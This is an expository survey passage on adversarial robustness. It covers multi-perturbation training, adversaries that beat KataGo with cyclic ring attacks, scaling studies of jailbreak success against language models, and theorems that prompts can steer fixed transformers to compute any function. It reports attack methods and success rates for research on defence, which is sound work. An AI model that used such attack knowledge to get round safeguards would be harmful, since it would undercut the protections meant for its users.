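*Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) proves that on some tasks, adding more attacks to training cannot fix poor transfer. The proof uses a task from Tsipras and colleagues, in which one strong feature usually equals the label, +1 or −1, and thousands of weak features are each slightly correlated with the label.

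The earlier example had 10,000 weak features, each with a mean of 0.03 times the label, and a maximum-norm attacker with a limit of 0.06, who could reverse the weak features but not the strong one. An ℓ1 attacker with a total budget of 2 can flip the strong feature from 1 to −1, but can change the sum of the weak features, which is typically about 300, by at most 2.

Suppose one attack lowers every weak feature of class +1 inputs by 0.06, and another flips the strong feature of class −1 inputs. The two sets of attacked inputs then have exactly the same distribution, with the strong feature usually +1 and the weak features averaging −0.03. No classifier can tell which class such an input came from, even with a larger network or more data, so doing better against one attack means doing worse against the other. Averaged over the two attacks, every classifier is wrong at least half the time,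 which is no better than a classifier that ignores its input.

Real images may not behave like this. Tramèr and Boneh therefore trained networks on two kinds of attack at once, using whichever was stronger on each image. They also tested blended attacks, which divide the allowed perturbation between the two kinds. The maximum-norm limit was 0.3 for MNIST and 4/255 for CIFAR-10.

| Dataset and attacks | Separate networks, each against its own attack | One network, worse of the two attacks | The same network, blended attack |
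|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, maximum norm and rotation with shift | 91.4% and 94.6% | 83.8% | 62.6% |
| CIFAR-10, maximum norm and rotation with shift | 71.0% and about 83% | 65.7% | 56.0% |
| CIFAR-10, maximum norm and ℓ1 | 71.0% and 66.2% | 61.1% | 58.0% |

Joint training was far better than training on one attack and relying on the robustness to transfer to others. The accuracy of the CIFAR-10 network trained only in the maximum norm fell to 8.7% when the attacker could also choose rotations and shifts. The jointly trained networks still did worse than the separately trained ones, and a blended attack that training had not included lowered the joint networks' accuracy further.

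The joint networks reached 100% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training data, so a shortage of capacity does not explain the loss on that dataset. Tramèr and Boneh also describe an easy improvement that training did not find. Rotating or shifting a CIFAR-10 image leaves black pixels at its border. A network could detect these pixels and apply whichever of the two separate solutions suits the attack. By their figures, this would give an average accuracy of about 77% over the two attacks, compared with 73.0% for the better of their joint networks.

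Training against three norms at once on MNIST gave worse results, with an accuracy of only about 50%. Like the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, this one had learned to threshold its pixels, a defence suited to the maximum norm. An attacker using another norm can push a few pixels past the threshold, but the gradient below it is zero, so gradient-based attacks did not find these changes. The network therefore looked robust to the attacks used in training, and only attacks that do not need gradients exposed the weakness. Multi-step attacks had avoided the misleading gradients of one-step training, but they did not overcome the zero gradients here.

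### Go programs that play better than people

The board game Go should be a much easier case. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues point out that the best programs are far stronger than any human, an attacker can make only legal moves, and playing well does not conflict with resisting attack. Go is also finite and has no hidden information, so at least one side has a strategy that never loses, and a large enough network could represent it.

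In 2023 Tony Wang and colleagues trained an adversary that won 97% of its games against KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. The adversary plays badly enough to lose to amateurs. It wins by drawing KataGo into forming a ring of stones, and KataGo doesn't recognize that the ring is in danger until it is too late to save it. People easily learn to defend against this "cyclic" attack.

Tseng and colleagues examined three defences. KataGo's developers had already added cyclic positions to a small share of the program's training games, and the resulting networks never lost to the original adversary. The researchers also ran nine rounds of adversarial training, in each of which the program learned to beat the latest adversary and a new adversary then learned to beat the program. Finally, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer to test whether the convolutional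 architecture caused the vulnerability.

They then trained new adversaries against each defended program. A program's strength depends on how many search steps, called visits, it takes before each move. KataGo is superhuman with about 64 visits, while the transformer needs about 32,768 to play at the level of top humans.

| Defence | New attack | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
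| Cyclic positions, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| Cyclic positions, December 2023 | A new, non-cyclic type | 512 | 91% |
| Cyclic positions, May 2024 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds | Cyclic, from the final round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds | Cyclic, trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds | Cyclic, trained separately | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

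Training the non-cyclic adversary took 6% of the computation used to train its victim, and training the separate adversary against the nine-round program took less than 5%. But the defences made attacks harder. The separate adversary stopped improving before it could beat the nine-round program when the program used a lot of search, whereas the original adversary had quickly learned to beat the undefended KataGo under those conditions.

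In each round of training, the program soon won more than 95% of its games at 256 visits against the adversary that round targeted. This skill did not carry over to slightly different rings, though people find them all about equally easy to handle. The program seems to have memorized particular attacks more than it learned the general rule. Tseng and colleagues think a large enough collection of attacks might still produce a fully robust program. In their nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them, so a faster way to find varied attacks would help most. They also suggest training against many different strategies, since a program that only plays itself may never encounter such positions.

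### Language models

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or parts of words), so an attacker cannot change the input by an arbitrarily small amount. If the length is limited, there are finitely many inputs, and a network with enough hidden units can in principle give the right answer to every one. But there are far too many to list, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ sequences of 100 tokens.

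It is also hard to define a perturbation set for text. Adding the word "not" can reverse the meaning of a film review, while rewriting the whole review may leave its meaning unchanged. People may even disagree about whether a chatbot should help with a request or refuse it.

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, avoided much of this difficulty by using mainly classification tasks, such as detecting spam, and attacks that add a little text without changing the right answer. They tested two families of models, ranging from 7.6 million to about 14 billion parameters. An attack's success rate is the share of correctly classified inputs that it makes the model misclassify.

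Without safety training, larger models were not reliably more robust. On film reviews, one attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model in one family and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, the same attack succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one about fifty times smaller. Among safety-trained chat models tested on harmful requests, larger models were consistently more robust.

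Another comparison suggests that training matters more than size. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) tested seven models with attempts to get around their safety training. Larger models tended to be less vulnerable, but the correlation between size and vulnerability (−0.64) was not statistically significant (p = 0.12). Attacks succeeded 62.0% of the time on a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters and 18.4% of the time on a Llama model with 8 billion.

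Larger models did worse in some tests. *A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models* (2025) reports that certain attacks succeeded more often against larger models. The effect was weaker in GPT models, which the paper attributes to stronger safety training. *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025) found that the smallest model in each family tested was the most robust to one kind of attack.

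Howe and colleagues found clearer benefits from size when they used adversarial training. Larger models needed fewer adversarial examples to reach a given level of robustness, but more computation. Their robustness also often transferred better to a kind of attack that training had not included. This is some of the best evidence that extra capacity helps against perturbations not covered in training, though it comes from models far smaller than the leading systems of 2026.

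Attackers can also use more computation. At every model size that Howe and colleagues studied, attacks succeeded more often when attacker and defender both doubled their computation. The attacker's advantage shrank as models grew, so defenders might eventually gain the advantage, but only if the trend continues well beyond the sizes tested.

### Prompts as universal approximators

Classical universal approximation theorems change a network's weights to approximate different functions. *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2024) gives a less reassuring result, in which the weights stay fixed and only the prompt changes. It proves that a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, can have weights such that, for any continuous function, some prompt makes the transformer approximate that function as closely as desired.

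The proof uses attention, the operation by which a transformer takes a weighted average of information from different parts of its input. The attacker, or any other user, puts a list of vectors called a prefix in front of the input. Each vector contains a reference point p on a sphere and the value the target function should have there. For an input x on the same sphere, the attention head gives each value a weight proportional to

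exp(λ p · x)

The dot product p · x is largest when p is closest to x, so nearby reference points get most of the weight in the average. With λ = 100, a point half a radian (about 29 degrees) from x gets about 0.000005 times the weight of a point at x. More reference points and a larger λ give a closer approximation, just as more and narrower bumps do in the classical proof.

In his Oxford thesis, *Universal In-context Approximation* (2025), Petrov asks whether it is possible at all to prevent a transformer from behaving badly, since if prompts can make a model compute any function, they can make it compute a harmful one. He adds that the proof needs very particular weights, which are unlikely to arise from training on real data, so the risk may not apply to actual models.

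Hsu and Lai (2026) weaken that reservation in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*. They prove that a one-layer transformer with random, untrained weights can almost always be steered in the same way. *Ask, and it shall be given* (2025) proves a related result, that a single fixed transformer can compute any computable function given the right prompt.

These theorems do not show that a given trained model is vulnerable. Safety training changes the weights, and a model whose weights made it ignore its prompt entirely would be impossible to steer. Hsu and Lai's prompts are also vectors of arbitrary real numbers, so a user who can only type text cannot enter them directly. Petrov explains how to encode such vectors as text, but only for a transformer designed to decode them.

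The prompts can also be absurdly long. Petrov's bound on the length grows as

(1/η)^(10 + 14m + 4m²)

where η is the permitted error and m is the dimension of the sphere. On an ordinary sphere, with m = 2, halving the error multiplies the bound by 2⁵⁴, or about 2 × 10¹⁶. He notes that the bound may be far from the true minimum, and *A Theoretical Framework for Prompt Engineering* (2025) proves that much shorter prompts are enough for a transformer with a special activation function.

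In Petrov's construction, the prompt already contains the outputs that the model will produce. An attacker who wanted dangerous information would have to know it first, so the theorem has little bearing on attacks that extract knowledge stored in the weights. It is more relevant when attackers know exactly what they want the model to do, such as delete a particular file, and only need to get the model to do it.

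This argument has the same gap as the 2014 one. It shows that a harmful prompt exists for suitable weights, but not that an attacker can find it or that real models have such weights. Universal approximation therefore gives no general advantage to attackers or defenders.

### Patching symptoms or correcting a fault

People who work on AI alignment, which aims to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend, disagree about what adversarial examples mean. Some take them as a sign that machine learning does not, by default, learn the concepts people have in mind. On this view, adversarial training makes a network rely less on the particular features that the training attack exploits, but does not change whatever led the network to prefer such features.

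Others think this is an ordinary fault that is gradually being corrected. Image classifiers have tended to rely on texture where people rely on shape. Researchers measure this with pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. People go by shape about 96% of the time. ViT-22B, a vision transformer with 22 billion parameters that Google described in 2023, did so 87% of the time, more than any earlier model. Sceptics reply that researchers were deliberately trying to close this gap, so scale may not explain all of the improvement, and that such models still have adversarial examples.

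Adversarial training with Euclidean perturbations more than tripled the score on Kang and colleagues' measure of robustness to unforeseen attacks, with large gains against elastic warping and snow. Training that only patched symptoms should not help against such different attacks, so this result favours, at least in part, the idea that the fault is correctable. The Go results fit the idea of patching better, because nine rounds of training on cyclic attacks left the program open to another cyclic attack.

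The disagreement matters most for systems that search for actions that a learned model rates highly. A powerful search acts much like an attacker, because it will find any bad action that the model mistakenly rates highly. Adversarial training needs a perturbation set and the right answer for every input in it. When the set contains only inputs within a small ε of a known example, they can take that example's label, but the search may propose actions far from any known example. People could label these actions, but that is slow, and they may also misjudge unfamiliar cases.

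One reply is that an image classifier makes a snap judgement, whereas people handle unfamiliar situations by reflecting, experimenting and talking to one another. A system that could check its own judgements might be much more robust than its perception alone. KataGo is a limited test of this idea, because its search checks the network's initial output by looking ahead. More search lowered the attackers' win rates, but even at 65,536 visits per move the May 2024 program lost 56% of its games to the new cyclic attack.
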